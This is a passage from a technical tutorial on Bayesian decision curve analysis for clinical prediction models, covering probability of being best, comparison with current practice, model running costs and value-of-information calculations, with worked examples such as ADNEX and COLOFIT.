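In their main example, Cruz and Korthauer asked whether ADNEX, an ovarian cancer model that uses clinical and ultrasound findings on a mass in or near an ovary, should replace current practice. Of the 2,403 patients in the public data set they used, 980 (41%) had cancer. To represent current practice, they simulated the results of a hypothetical diagnostic test with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 88%.

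| Threshold | ADNEX's strongest competitor | ADNEX's gain over it (95% credible interval) | Reported P(best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Treat all | 0.014 (0.009 to 0.018) | ADNEX, over 99.9% |
| 41% | The simulated test | 0.003 (−0.014 to 0.019) | ADNEX, 74% |
| 50% | The simulated test | Negative | The test, 84% |

The 6% threshold comes from earlier work by Wynants and colleagues, who argued that a threshold this low is reasonable because missing an ovarian cancer is so harmful. In practice, doctors use thresholds from 10% to 40%. At 6%, the test is very unlikely to be the best strategy, because it misses about 186 of the 980 cancers and its net benefit works out to 0.326, against 0.370 for treating everyone. ADNEX's P(best) is therefore the same as its P(useful), and both are above 99.9%.

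The gain is almost certainly above zero, but Cruz and Korthauer point out that it must also outweigh any burden of using ADNEX that the net benefit leaves out, which varies from place to place. The gain of 0.014 equals the test harm for a doctor who would examine at most about 71 patients to find one cancer. If the doctor would examine at most 50, the harm is 0.020, and the interval implies a probability of less than 1% that the gain exceeds it. A modest change in the burden of the examination would therefore turn near-certainty that ADNEX is better than treating everyone into near-certainty that it is worse.

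At 41%, treat all and treat none both have a net benefit of about zero and the test has about 0.281, so the best strategy is either ADNEX or the test. The reported probability of 74% does not fit the reported interval. A normal curve with a mean of 0.003 and 95% of its area between −0.014 and 0.019 has a standard deviation of 0.0084, and about 64% of it lies above zero. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even the most favorable unrounded values give only about 67%. Skew is also an unlikely explanation, since the interval extends almost equally far on both sides of the mean. The same calculation for the heart attack model in Sadatsafavi and colleagues gives 77%, close to the 75.9% they counted.

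The width of the interval looks about right. Uncertainty about the test's sensitivity and specificity contributes a standard deviation of about 0.006, and a model of similar accuracy would contribute about the same, for a combined standard deviation of roughly 0.009. The error is therefore more likely to be in the 74% or in the mean. The mean would have to be about 0.005 to produce that probability. Cruz and Korthauer's 2023 preprint has the same three figures, so the journal's editing did not introduce the mismatch. A probability of 64% would make the case for replacing the test weaker than the article suggests, though ADNEX would still have the higher expected net benefit.

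The 41% threshold is also hard to justify clinically. Cruz and Korthauer chose it because it equals the prevalence, which keeps the share of patients the model labels high-risk close to the share who have cancer. But a threshold of 41% means that a missed cancer is only 1.4 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, while at 6% it is nearly 16 times as bad. Cruz and Korthauer leave out thresholds above 50% because missing an ovarian cancer is generally worse than a false alarm. The comparison at 41% illustrates an uncertain result well, but few doctors would need to make it.

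ADNEX can be compared with a score already used in practice, the Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI), which several national guidelines recommend. The RMI dates from 1990 and is based on a blood marker, menopausal status and five ultrasound features. *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2025) combined studies that had tested both on the same patients, though nearly all of these studies were at high risk of bias. The threshold was 10% for ADNEX and the customary 200 for the RMI. Among patients who had surgery, the probability of being useful in a new hospital was 96% for ADNEX and 15% for the RMI. An earlier review, *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, estimated this probability at 95% for ADNEX, even though the model's net benefit in a new hospital could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.65. Most of that range reflects differences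 in prevalence, which also change the net benefit of treating everyone.

When Barreñada and colleagues included patients whom doctors had monitored without surgery, the RMI's P(useful) rose from 15% to 58%. Its sensitivity was 61% in both groups. Including the monitored patients lowers the prevalence of cancer, which makes a low score more reassuring. With the RMI's accuracy among surgical patients and a prevalence of 40%, about 22% of patients with a low score would have cancer, so a doctor with a 10% threshold would want to refer them anyway. P(useful) therefore depends on the population as well as the model. Readers also can't work out how likely ADNEX is to beat the RMI from their P(useful) values of 96% and 15%, because each value compares one model with treat all and treat none. Comparing the two models with each other requires a pairwise probability.

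### When several good models compete

Suppose the hospital tests two versions of a model, and each has a gain over treat all of 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Both have a P(useful) above 99.9%. If the versions are almost the same, each is ahead of the other in about half the draws, so each has a P(best) of about 50%. In *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, Vickers and colleagues (2023) suggest that a probability just above 0.5 means considerable doubt about the model and a need for further research. That conclusion would be wrong here, because the hospital can be confident that both versions are useful and would lose almost nothing by choosing between them at random.

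If the two versions lead to the same decision for every patient, neither is ever strictly better. Taken literally, the definition then gives both a P(best) of zero in an analysis that compares them on the same patients, so the analyst has to decide how to count ties.

Adding more versions of a model can reverse the ranking by P(best). Suppose the hospital's developers supply five versions of the original model that differ only in rare cases. In the 80% of draws where the model beats treat all, one of the five comes first, so each has a P(best) of about 16%, while treat all still has 20%. A hospital that chose the strategy with the highest P(best) would treat everyone, although all five versions have a higher expected net benefit.

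Because bayesDCA draws separately for each model, the same comparison would go wrong in the other direction. Treat all would come first only when all five models got poor draws, so its P(best) would fall from 20% to less than 1%. The hospital would seem almost certain to gain from using one of the versions, but only because it had entered nearly the same model five times.

A weak competitor can also lower P(best) if its performance is uncertain enough. Suppose the hospital adds a new blood test that looks worse than the model on average but has been tried on very few patients. With so little data, the test's sensitivity will be excellent in some draws. If the test beats the model in 480 of the 3,200 draws where the model had been best, the model's P(best) drops from 80% to 68%. Its P(useful) is still 80%, because the test adds no information about the model. A larger study of the blood test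 would probably rule out the excellent values and restore most of the lost 12 percentage points.

### When the size of the gain matters

Even when only two strategies are serious candidates, the one with the higher expected net benefit can have the lower probability of being best. This happens when the posterior for the gain is skewed. For example, suppose a small clinic has the same prevalence (10%) and specificity (one in three) as the hospital, and knows both accurately from large records. It has tested the model on only four patients with the disease, and the model detected all four.

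Starting from a flat prior, the posterior for sensitivity is Beta(5, 1), which has a mean of 83.3%. This is below the 84.2% the model needs to break even with treat all at the 5% threshold, so treat all has the higher expected net benefit, by 0.0009. But the probability that the sensitivity is above 84.2% is 1 − 0.842⁵, or 58%, so treat all has a P(best) of only 42%. The model would probably be slightly better than treat all, with a gain of at most 0.016 if it missed no one, but it might be much worse, with a loss that could in principle be as large as 0.084.

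The hospital's posterior is skewed in the same direction, though less strongly. The share of cases that the model misses can't be below zero but could be well above the estimate, so if the estimate is far off, the model probably misses more cases than estimated.

A model can also have a very high P(best) when its gain hardly matters. Suppose a developer updates a model that already performs well and tests both versions on 100,000 patients. The two versions have the same false positives. The update detects 20 cases that the old version missed, and misses 7 that the old version detected. With a flat prior, those 27 patients give the update a P(best) of over 99%. Its gain is 13 true positives per 100,000 patients, or 0.00013. The hospital's original model has an expected gain more than 20 times as large, but a P(best) of only 80%.

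A pairwise probability with a suitable margin would show that the gain is trivial. If the update is worth installing only for a gain of at least 0.001, the probability of such a gain is practically zero. The margin helps less with the small clinic, because it still counts a small loss and a disastrous one the same. To distinguish them, the hospital has to average the size of the losses, as the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) does.

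### Probabilities across a range of thresholds

Software can plot P(best) at each threshold, but readers can easily mistake these separate probabilities for the probability that a model is best across a range of thresholds. A model whose P(best) is at least 95% at every threshold from 5% to 10% may have less than a 95% chance of being best across that whole range. If P(best) is 95% at each of five thresholds, the probability that the model is best at all five could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, and with 20 thresholds it could be as low as zero.

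The true figure is usually nearer the upper end of the range. Thresholds of 5% and 6% involve mostly the same patients, so a model that is truly best at one is likely to be best at the other. With the Bayesian bootstrap, the analyst can calculate the joint probability as the proportion of draws in which the model is best at every threshold. This can't be done with bayesDCA.

Not every decision needs the joint probability across thresholds. A patient whose threshold is 7% needs only the probability at 7%. A committee writing one recommendation for patients with many different thresholds has more reason to use the joint probability, though it can be too strict. If a model is best at every threshold except 5% in a posterior draw, and only narrowly beaten there, that draw counts against it as much as one in which it does harm at every threshold.

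### The same problem in health economics

Health economists have for years used a similar graph, the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. It shows the probability that each treatment or program is the most cost-effective, over a range of amounts that a health system might pay for an extra year of healthy life. An analyst runs a simulation thousands of times with different plausible inputs, converts health and costs to a single net benefit each time, and counts how often each option has the highest net benefit. Plotting P(best) across risk thresholds uses the same calculation, but replaces the amount paid for health with the exchange rate between true and false positives. Vickers and colleagues noted the resemblance when they proposed reporting the probability that a model is the superior strategy.

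Acceptability curves share P(best)'s main weakness. They count only how often each option comes first, so an option that finishes a close second in every simulation has a probability of zero. *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty* (Wolff, Qendri and colleagues, 2022) applied nine kinds of graph to published simulations. In one simulation, which compared 36 breast cancer screening schedules with no screening, the schedule with the highest expected net benefit had less than a 20% probability of being the most cost-effective at some prices. In a comparison of 108 schedules for monitoring lung cancer, the curves were too low and too crowded to be of much use.

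Wolff and colleagues preferred a graph of expected loss, which is the average across simulations of how far an option falls short of the best one in that simulation. For breast cancer screening, the graph showed that choosing the second-best schedule instead of the best would increase expected loss by at most €250. This is much more helpful than knowing that no schedule was likely to be the best. They also proposed a heat map that combines expected loss with the probability of being best. A hospital comparing several versions of a risk model could make the same plots from its posterior draws.

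Barton, Briggs and Fenwick, in *Optimal Cost-Effectiveness Decisions*, showed that the best option on average may never have the highest probability of being cost-effective, at any willingness-to-pay threshold. They concluded that acceptability curves should not determine which option to choose. They also found that the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) can rise while the probability of a wrong decision falls, because EVPI also depends on how much is lost when the decision is wrong. For example, a hospital with a 30% chance of being wrong by an average of 0.001 has an expected loss of 0.0003, but if the chance is 10% and the average error is 0.005, the expected loss is 0.0005.

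### What a p value leaves out

Unlike P(best), a p value is calculated by assuming that the two strategies have the same net benefit. It is the probability, under that assumption, of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed, so it can't be the probability that the strategies are equal or that the model is better.

Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical model for deciding which men need a prostate biopsy, tested on 600 patients. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.1674, against 0.1574 for biopsying everyone, and the p value for the difference is 0.058. With a flat prior and a sample of this size, the posterior probability that the model is better is close to one minus half the p value, or about 97%. Many readers would nonetheless conclude that the benefit is unproven, because the p value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. At a 7.5% threshold, the p value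 is 0.8 and the posterior probability is about 60%, so the data hardly favor either strategy. A p value that high is easy to mistake for evidence that the strategies are equally good.

In this simple case, the posterior probability can be calculated from the p value, so it contains no extra evidence. Its advantage is that it is the quantity the hospital wants to know. The calculation can also include prior information, cover more than two strategies at once, and use any margin the hospital chooses. But the hospital has to defend its prior, which a p value doesn't require.

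## Treat all, treat none and the practice actually in place

P(useful), the probability that the hospital's model beats both treating everyone and treating no one, is 80%. But adopting the model means giving up the hospital's current practice, so the hospital also needs the pairwise probability that the model beats that practice, and P(best), the probability that the model is the best strategy available.

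The answers can differ a lot, even with the same 1,000 patients. If the hospital currently treats no one, the model's gain over current practice is its whole net benefit, 0.0564. That is six standard deviations above zero, so the model is almost certainly an improvement. But there is about a one in five chance that treating everyone would be better than using the model, and treating everyone, which requires no model, has an expected net benefit of 0.0535.

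Suppose the hospital already uses a blood test that detects 85 of the 100 cases and is positive in 500 of the 900 healthy patients. Its net benefit is 0.085 − 0.500/19, or 0.0587, which is higher than the model's. The uncertainty in this comparison depends on how often the model and the test disagree. Suppose the model detects 8 cases that the test misses, and the test detects 5 that the model misses. If, among healthy patients, only the model is positive in 180 and only the test in 80, the standard deviation of the difference in net benefit is about 0.0037.

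| Current practice | Model's expected gain over it | Probability that the model beats it | Probability that the model is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat none | 0.056 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Treat all | 0.003 | 80% | 80% |
| The blood test | −0.002 | About 27% | At most 27% |

The model's P(useful) is about 80% in every row. If a paper reported only that figure, a hospital that should probably keep its blood test would get the same encouragement to adopt the model as a hospital that currently treats no one and should clearly change that policy.

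### When a default is real practice

Sometimes doctors already follow one of the defaults. In the 2016 prostate example, Vickers and colleagues describe biopsy as current practice for all men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, and no obvious benign cause for it. A doctor who adopted their hypothetical marker at a 10% threshold would therefore have made care slightly worse. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) gives a similar example, a biopsy model whose curve looks best at thresholds of 25% to 50%. At typical biopsy thresholds, which are around 10%, using the model would do harm compared with biopsying everyone.

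Whether a practice counts as treat all depends on who is in the data. Biopsying every man with a raised PSA is treat all if the study includes only men with a raised PSA. In a study of all men over 50, the same practice uses PSA as a test to select men for biopsy, and that test has its own sensitivity and specificity. Treat none is current practice when the hospital has not yet offered a new intervention to anyone.

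For many conditions, current practice is neither to treat everyone nor to treat no one. Doctors in an emergency department, for example, treat only some patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis* measures each model's gain over treating all or treating none, whichever does better at the same threshold. A positive result doesn't show whether the model improves on doctors who are already looking for sepsis.

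Treat all and treat none are worth plotting even when nobody follows them, because a practice that does worse than either should change whether or not a model is adopted. Which of the two is harder to beat depends on the prevalence. In *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016) plotted one marker at three prevalences. At 35%, the marker's net benefit was well above that of treat none over most of the threshold range, but not always above that of treat all. At 1%, treat all had a negative net benefit except at very low thresholds.

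Treat all may also be impossible. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, use the term "realized net benefit" for the net benefit a strategy can achieve with limited resources. Suppose the hospital can treat only 400 of every 1,000 patients. If it treats them in order of arrival, it would treat 40 with the disease and 360 without, for a net benefit of 0.0211. If it picks 400 at random from the 688 whom the model puts above the threshold, it would treat about 51 with the disease, for a net benefit of 0.0328. The model's advantage is then 0.012, about three times the 0.0038 it had when the hospital could treat everyone.

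### Putting current practice on the curve

An existing test with a yes-or-no result is easy to add to the analysis. Vickers and colleagues (2008) set the predicted probability to 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. The same patients count as positive at every threshold, and only the weight on false positives changes with the threshold. A guideline rule, such as "refer anyone over 60 with anemia", can be coded the same way once the analyst has identified the patients who meet it. For a points score, the analyst needs either the cut-off that doctors use in practice or a conversion from points to predicted risk.

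A single curve for everyone can mislead when guidelines set different thresholds for different groups, as some do. In an example by Kerr and colleagues, a model had a net benefit of 0.196 at a 40% threshold in the whole population but only 0.143 in the subgroup to which that threshold applied. They recommend a separate analysis for each group.

Comparing the model with existing practice requires a result from both for every patient. Published figures for a test's sensitivity and specificity are enough for a rough comparison, like the one with the simulated test in the ADNEX example, but not for identifying which patients the test gets wrong. Every patient also needs a reliable diagnosis, whatever the existing practice recommended. If only patients with a positive blood test go on to a definitive examination, many of the cases the test misses will never enter the records, and its sensitivity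 will look higher than it is.

Treatment creates a further difficulty when the model predicts a future event. Kerr and colleagues define risk as the chance of a bad outcome without the intervention. If a doctor's treatment prevents a heart attack, the records contain a treated patient who had no heart attack. An analyst who ignores the effect of treatment will count the doctor's correct decision to treat as a false positive.

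Current practice is often clinicians' own judgement, which researchers usually have to collect deliberately. The simplest way is to ask the doctor, for each patient, "Would you treat?" and analyse the answer as a yes-or-no test result. Asking for a probability instead gives a full curve, but it compares the model with a doctor who always acts on their stated probabilities, which real doctors may not do.

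Doctors have to say whether they would treat each patient before they see the model's prediction. Suppose the hospital's doctors, working alone, would treat 80 of the 100 patients with the disease and 500 of the 900 without it. Their net benefit is 0.0537, compared with 0.0564 for the model. If they answer after seeing the predictions, they may treat 4 more patients with the disease and 20 more without it, which would raise their net benefit to 0.0566. The model then appears to add nothing, because its predictions have already improved the doctors' decisions. If the predictions had made those decisions worse, the comparison would have overstated the model's advantage.

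### Opting in and opting out

The usual form of net benefit suits a hospital that treats no one unless the model recommends it. This opt-in form starts from zero and counts the cases gained. Where treatment is the standard of care, the model is used to identify low-risk patients who can safely go without it. The software package *rmda* has an opt-out setting for this. Rousson and Zumbrunn draw the same distinction between net benefit for the treated and net benefit for the untreated.

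The opt-out form counts true negatives and subtracts a penalty for each false negative:

NB (opt-out) = TN/*n* − ((1 − *t*)/*t*) × FN/*n*

At the 5% threshold, (1 − *t*)/*t* is 19, so the hospital's model has an opt-out net benefit of 0.300 − 19 × 0.012, or 0.072. Treating everyone produces no true or false negatives, so its opt-out net benefit is zero. Treating no one has an opt-out net benefit of 0.900 − 19 × 0.100, or −1.

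The 0.072 is the same 72 fewer false positives per 1,000 patients that came from multiplying the model's gain over treat all by 19. This is always so, because a little algebra turns the opt-out formula into

NB (opt-out) = (NB − NB of treat all) / *w*

Switching forms therefore subtracts the same amount from every strategy's net benefit and rescales the result. It can't change how the strategies rank in any posterior draw, so P(useful), P(best) and the pairwise probabilities stay the same.

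The choice of form does change which strategy is free of sampling uncertainty. Whatever the prevalence, treat none scores zero in the opt-in form and treat all scores zero in the opt-out form. The opt-in band around the model is well clear of zero, but that only shows that the model beats treating no one. The opt-out band runs from about −0.1 to nearly 0.2, which includes zero, so the reader can see directly that the comparison with treat all is unsettled. That alone is a good enough reason for a hospital that currently treats everyone to plot the opt-out form.

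Kerr and colleagues suggest another rescaling, which divides the opt-in net benefit by the prevalence so that a perfect model scores 100%. On this scale, the hospital's model scores 56% and treating everyone scores 53%.

### What the model costs to use

All of these figures leave out the burden of using the model, called the test harm. If the hospital would run the model on at most 500 patients to find one case, the test harm is 1/500, or 2 net true positives per 1,000 patients.

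Staff time can go on the same scale. At the 5% threshold, the model raises 688 alerts per 1,000 patients. If a nurse spends three minutes on each, the alerts take about 34 hours, which at $60 an hour costs roughly $2 per patient. A hospital that would pay $1,000 for one more true positive should enter this cost as 2/1,000, which is again 0.002. The accuracy of the conversion depends on the $1,000 figure, but leaving the cost out treats it as zero.

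For a hospital that currently treats everyone, a cost of 0.002 takes away most of the expected gain:

| | No running cost | Cost of 2 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain over treat all | 0.0029 | 0.0009 |
| Probability of a real gain | 80% | 63% |

For a hospital that currently treats no one, the model's expected gain over current practice falls only slightly, from 0.056 to 0.054. But the chance that treating everyone would be better than using the model rises from 20% to 37%.

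Vickers and colleagues subtract the same test harm at every threshold, which is right for a scan or a blood sample that every patient needs. The burden of alerts depends on how many patients are above the threshold, so the amount subtracted should fall as the threshold rises. If the threshold already reflects the treatment's harms and costs, subtracting them again would count them twice. If the model would replace a test that has its own harms or costs, the analysis should subtract only the difference between the two.

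Net benefit is measured per decision, so a hospital has to spread any one-off cost over all the decisions it expects to make with the model. Suppose installing the model and training the staff costs $20,000, which at $1,000 per true positive is equivalent to 20 true positives. Over 20,000 patients that is 0.001 per patient, but over 2,000 patients it is 0.010, more than three times the model's expected gain before any costs. With a running cost of 0.002 as well, the hospital would need to use the model for more than 20,000 patients to break even in expectation. Two hospitals with identical evidence can therefore reach different decisions because one is larger. How cautious a hospital should be also depends on whether it can recover the $20,000 if the model turns out badly.

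Some of the largest downsides may be hard to foresee. The Strategy Unit's *Is risk stratification likely* (2021) describes a study in which general practices received a risk prediction tool, with training and support for their staff. Unplanned hospital admissions, emergency department visits and overall healthcare costs all rose. A decision curve would not have predicted this, because its formula counts only correct and incorrect classifications, on the assumption that nothing else about care changes.

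### A model against the rule in force

In the United Kingdom, general practitioners send patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer a fecal immunochemical test (FIT), which measures blood in the stool. A result of at least 10 micrograms per gram usually leads to urgent referral, but about 10 in 11 patients with a positive result don't have cancer. COLOFIT is a regression model that adds age, sex and two routine blood measurements to the FIT result, in the hope of sparing some of these patients a colonoscopy. It is compared with the referral rule that doctors actually follow.

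*External validation of the COLOFIT colorectal cancer risk prediction model* (Tamm, Shine and colleagues, 2025) applied COLOFIT to the records of 51,477 patients in Oxfordshire, 659 of whom had bowel cancer. At a cut-off chosen to catch exactly as many cancers as the FIT rule, COLOFIT would have referred 111 patients per 1,000 instead of 120, about 8% fewer. Yet the decision curves showed no clear difference between FIT alone and recalibrated versions of COLOFIT.

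Those two findings are compatible. The cut-off was a risk of 0.68%, and at that threshold one missed cancer counts as much as 146 unnecessary referrals. Nine fewer referrals per 1,000 patients therefore count as about 0.06 net true positives. The highest possible net benefit on the plot is the prevalence, 12.8 per 1,000, so a difference of 0.06 would be invisible. In the opt-out form, the difference would be 9 per 1,000, which might matter to a clinic short of colonoscopy appointments.

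The 8% also benefits from hindsight, because Tamm and colleagues picked the cut-off using the same patients. The result varied from a 23% reduction in the first half of 2022 to a 2% increase a year later. They also simulated carrying each period's cut-off forward to the next, as a hospital would have to do in practice. In the second half of 2022 this would have cut referrals by 29% but missed 2 more of the 104 cancers than the FIT rule did. That is about 306 unnecessary referrals avoided for 2 extra cancers missed, a net gain at any threshold above roughly 0.65%. But the 95% interval ran from 7 more cancers missed to 2 more found, so at a threshold of 1% the change could have been a gain or a loss.

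A similar trade-off appears in *COLOFIT*, the article on the model's development. In one group of 30,291 patients, 328 had bowel cancer. Referring everyone with a predicted risk above 1% would have led to 1,495 fewer colonoscopies than the FIT rule, but 8 more missed cancers. Of the colonoscopies avoided, 1,487 would have been in patients without cancer. A 1% threshold treats one missed cancer as equivalent to 99 unnecessary colonoscopies, so avoiding these 1,487 is worth about 15 true positives. Subtracting the 8 missed cancers leaves a net gain of about 7. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than 186 unnecessary colonoscopies would keep the FIT rule.

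Seven net true positives among 30,291 patients is one per 4,300, so even a small added burden per patient could cancel the gain. GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, describes a pathway in which GPs order a full blood count along with the FIT, discuss the COLOFIT score with the patient and record it. Few patients in Oxfordshire would have needed an extra blood test, because results were missing for only 5.9% of them. If everyone had needed one, not many doctors would have ordered 4,300 extra blood counts to find one more cancer. Every patient would still need the discussion and the record-keeping. Tamm and colleagues also recommend monitoring, which would cover everyone too, because the best cut-off moved between 0.47% and 1.28% over the study.

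### Machine learning against scores and clinicians

Machine-learning models are seldom compared with anything so specific. *Machine learning-based prediction model for 28-day mortality in acute kidney injury patients* compares a model with five established severity scores in patients who also had cirrhosis. At thresholds up to 25%, all of them did about equally well. Between 25% and 75%, the model's net benefit fell from 0.35 to 0.20, while the scores' net benefit dropped towards zero. This is good evidence that the model predicts death better than the scores do, but weaker evidence about practice, because a severity score is current practice only if doctors use it to make a decision, and no single treatment has reasonable thresholds all the way from 0 to 100%. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* lists failing to specify the decision as the first error and showing too wide a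 range of thresholds as the second.

*Prediction of obstructive coronary artery disease in people living with HIV* reports that machine-learning models had a higher net benefit than existing risk scores at thresholds from 0 to 70%. This can't be true at 0%, where the models and the scores would both treat everyone. In heart surgery, where surgeons have used risk scores for years, the review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* found that few machine-learning studies included a decision curve. In a large comparison based on a national database, machine learning had a modest advantage over the established score.

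Other studies compare models only with the defaults. *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* tests a model for predicting an inflammatory reaction after repair of an aortic aneurysm. At a 20% threshold, the model's net benefit in later patients was 5.9 per 100, compared with −4.0 for treating everyone and zero for treating no one. A gain of 5.9 per 100 is large, and it applies to a hospital that now does nothing to prevent the syndrome. A hospital whose surgeons already select some patients for extra care would need to know how well the surgeons choose.

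Studies that include clinicians tend to compare accuracy, the share of correct predictions. For fixed yes-or-no predictions, the difference in accuracy equals the difference in net benefit at a threshold of 50%, where a false positive and a missed case count the same. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* reports an accuracy of 0.67 for a machine-learning model and 0.63 for therapists who predicted whether their patients would stop injuring themselves. The model's net benefit at 50% was therefore 0.04 higher, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.65).

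The gap was much wider in *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure*, where the model scored 79 out of 100 and the median clinician 52. The model had higher sensitivity and slightly lower specificity than the clinicians. If the decision were whether to watch a very small baby's feeding more closely, a sensible threshold would be far below 50%. False alarms would then count for less, and the accuracy figures would probably understate the model's lead over the clinicians.

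## What uncertainty costs and what more data is worth

If the hospital follows its model instead of treating everyone, there is a 20% chance that it has made the wrong choice. How much this matters depends on how much net benefit it would lose by being wrong. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) combines the chance of being wrong with the size of the loss. It is the net benefit the hospital should expect to lose per decision because it has to choose before knowing which strategy is best.

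### The loss in each draw

Each posterior draw is one possible version of the truth. The hospital can't tell which version is right, so it picks the strategy with the highest mean net benefit, which is the model. The analyst then goes through the draws and notes how far the model falls short of the best strategy in each. For the three example draws:

| Draw | NB, follow the model | NB, treat all | NB of the better one | Loss from following the model |
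|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0723 | 0.0684 | 0.0723 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0455 | 0.0474 | 0.0474 | 0.0019 |
| 3 | 0.0471 | 0.0421 | 0.0471 | 0 |
| Average | 0.0550 | 0.0526 | 0.0556 | 0.0006 |

The average loss is the EVPI. It equals the mean of the maximum minus the maximum of the means:

EVPI = E[max(NB of model, NB of treat all, 0)] − max(E[NB of model], E[NB of treat all], 0)

The zeros are the net benefit of treating no one. The first term is the net benefit the hospital would get on average if it could learn each strategy's true net benefit before choosing, and the second is what it expects to get if it has to choose now. Over the full set of draws the two terms are about 0.0569 and 0.0564, so the hospital's EVPI is about 0.0005, or 5 net true positives per 10,000 decisions.

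The hospital's EVPI is the 20% chance that its choice is wrong multiplied by the average loss when it is wrong, about 0.0025. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, call the first factor the "risk of decision reversal" and suggest reporting it alongside the EVPI. P(best) reflects only this first factor. The small clinic, which tested its model on four cases, would choose to treat everyone, with a P(best) of 42%. Its EVPI is about 0.005, ten times the hospital's. Two almost identical versions of a good model would have a similar P(best), about 50% each, but the EVPI for choosing between them would be close to zero.

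EVPI depends on how close the strategies are as well as on the amount of data. If the model had missed 16 of the 100 cases instead of 12, treating everyone would have been narrowly ahead and the EVPI would have been about 0.0012, more than twice as high with the same number of patients. A running cost of 0.002 per patient also brings the strategies closer. It lowers the model's expected gain to 0.0009 and raises the EVPI to about 0.0011, so an analysis that omits the cost understates the value of further research.

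The prior affects EVPI more than it affected the gain. EVPI is 0.0005 with the flat prior, about 0.0003 with the Bayesian bootstrap, and about 0.0001 with the prior based on the developers' reported sensitivity. EVPI comes entirely from the draws in which the model does worse than the alternative, which are also the draws most affected by the few imaginary patients a prior adds.

For ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, Cruz and Korthauer report a highest EVPI of about 0.003 across the thresholds they considered. Doctors making 1,000 decisions a year would therefore lose at most 3 net true positives a year to uncertainty, or at most 30 if they made 10,000 decisions. A value of that size is consistent with the near tie between ADNEX and the simulated test at thresholds above 41%. At 6%, ADNEX is almost certainly better than treating everyone, so the EVPI is practically zero and more data of the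 same kind would be worth nothing, unless the burden of the examination makes the choice uncertain again.

### Heart attacks in the United States

Sadatsafavi and colleagues introduced this use of EVPI with a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They fitted the model to 17,796 patients from outside the United States in the GUSTO-I trial, then randomly drew 500 of the trial's 23,034 American patients to imitate a validation study of typical size. They chose a risk threshold of 2%, above which more aggressive clot-dissolving treatment would be justified.

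The model's net benefit was 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everyone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0050 to 0.0055. The model had the highest net benefit in 75.9% of 10,000 bootstrap samples. Average net benefit across the samples was 0.0699 when the best strategy was chosen in each one and 0.0694 when the model was always used, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was 0.0005.

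An EVPI is a loss per decision, so the total loss depends on the number of decisions. About 800,000 heart attacks occur in the United States each year. With an EVPI of 0.0005, a panel writing a national guideline could expect to lose 400 true positives a year to uncertainty, equivalent to 19,600 unnecessary treatments at an exchange rate of 49 to 1. Sadatsafavi and colleagues concluded that collecting more data seemed justified. The running example has the same EVPI, but a hospital that expects to use its model for 20,000 patients would lose only about 10 true positives in all, so a study that is clearly worthwhile for the panel may not be worthwhile for the hospital.

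When Sadatsafavi and colleagues used all 23,034 American patients, the EVPI at the 2% threshold fell to zero.

Relative EVPI compares the loss with what the model is expected to add. If the model has the highest expected net benefit, it is

relative EVPI = (expected gain + EVPI) / expected gain

where the gain is over the better of treat all and treat none. The heart attack model has a relative EVPI of 0.0025/0.0020, or 1.25, which means that perfect information would increase the gain by 25%. For the hospital the increase is about 17%. The 2021 article devised this ratio for a different stage, the development of a model, where perfect information means knowing the correct risk for every combination of predictors. With 1,000 patients to develop a heart attack model, the correct risks would have increased the gain by 87%.

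Relative EVPI needs careful interpretation because a small gain can make it large. If the model has no expected gain but might still be the best strategy, the ratio is infinite, as for the small clinic. If even perfect information would add nothing to the default strategies, the ratio is undefined. Multiplying the EVPI by the number of decisions avoids both problems.

### What a study of a given size would add

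No real study provides perfect information. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the net benefit per decision that the hospital should expect to gain from a study of a particular size:

EVSI = E[highest mean NB after the new data] − highest mean NB now

The outer average is over all the results the study might produce. A study has value only if some of those results would change the decision. As the study gets larger, EVSI approaches its upper limit, EVPI.

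Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, give a fast algorithm that starts from Cruz and Korthauer's Beta posteriors. For a study of *N* patients it works as follows:

1. Draw a prevalence, a sensitivity and a specificity from the current posteriors. Treat them as the truth for this round, and calculate each strategy's true net benefit.
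2. Simulate the study. Draw the number of patients with the disease from a binomial distribution with *N* trials, then the number of them whom the model detects, then the number of healthy patients below the threshold.
3. Add the simulated counts to the current Beta distributions and take the new means.
4. Calculate each strategy's net benefit from the new means and choose the highest.
5. Record the chosen strategy's true net benefit from step 1.
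6. Repeat many times. Average the recorded values and subtract the highest current mean net benefit.

Suppose the hospital is considering a study of 1,000 more patients, and the first simulation round takes the second example draw as the truth, with a prevalence of 9.5%, a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 34%. Treating everyone then has the higher true net benefit, by 0.0019. In the simulated study, 95 patients might have the disease, 18 of whom the model misses, and 308 healthy patients might fall below the threshold. Adding these to the existing counts gives a mean net benefit of 0.0510 for the model and 0.0504 for treating everyone. The hospital would still choose the model, and the algorithm records the model's true net benefit, 0.0455. If the model had missed 20 of the 95, the hospital would have switched to treating everyone, and the algorithm would have recorded 0.0474. EVSI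 is lower than EVPI because some studies fail to correct a mistaken choice.

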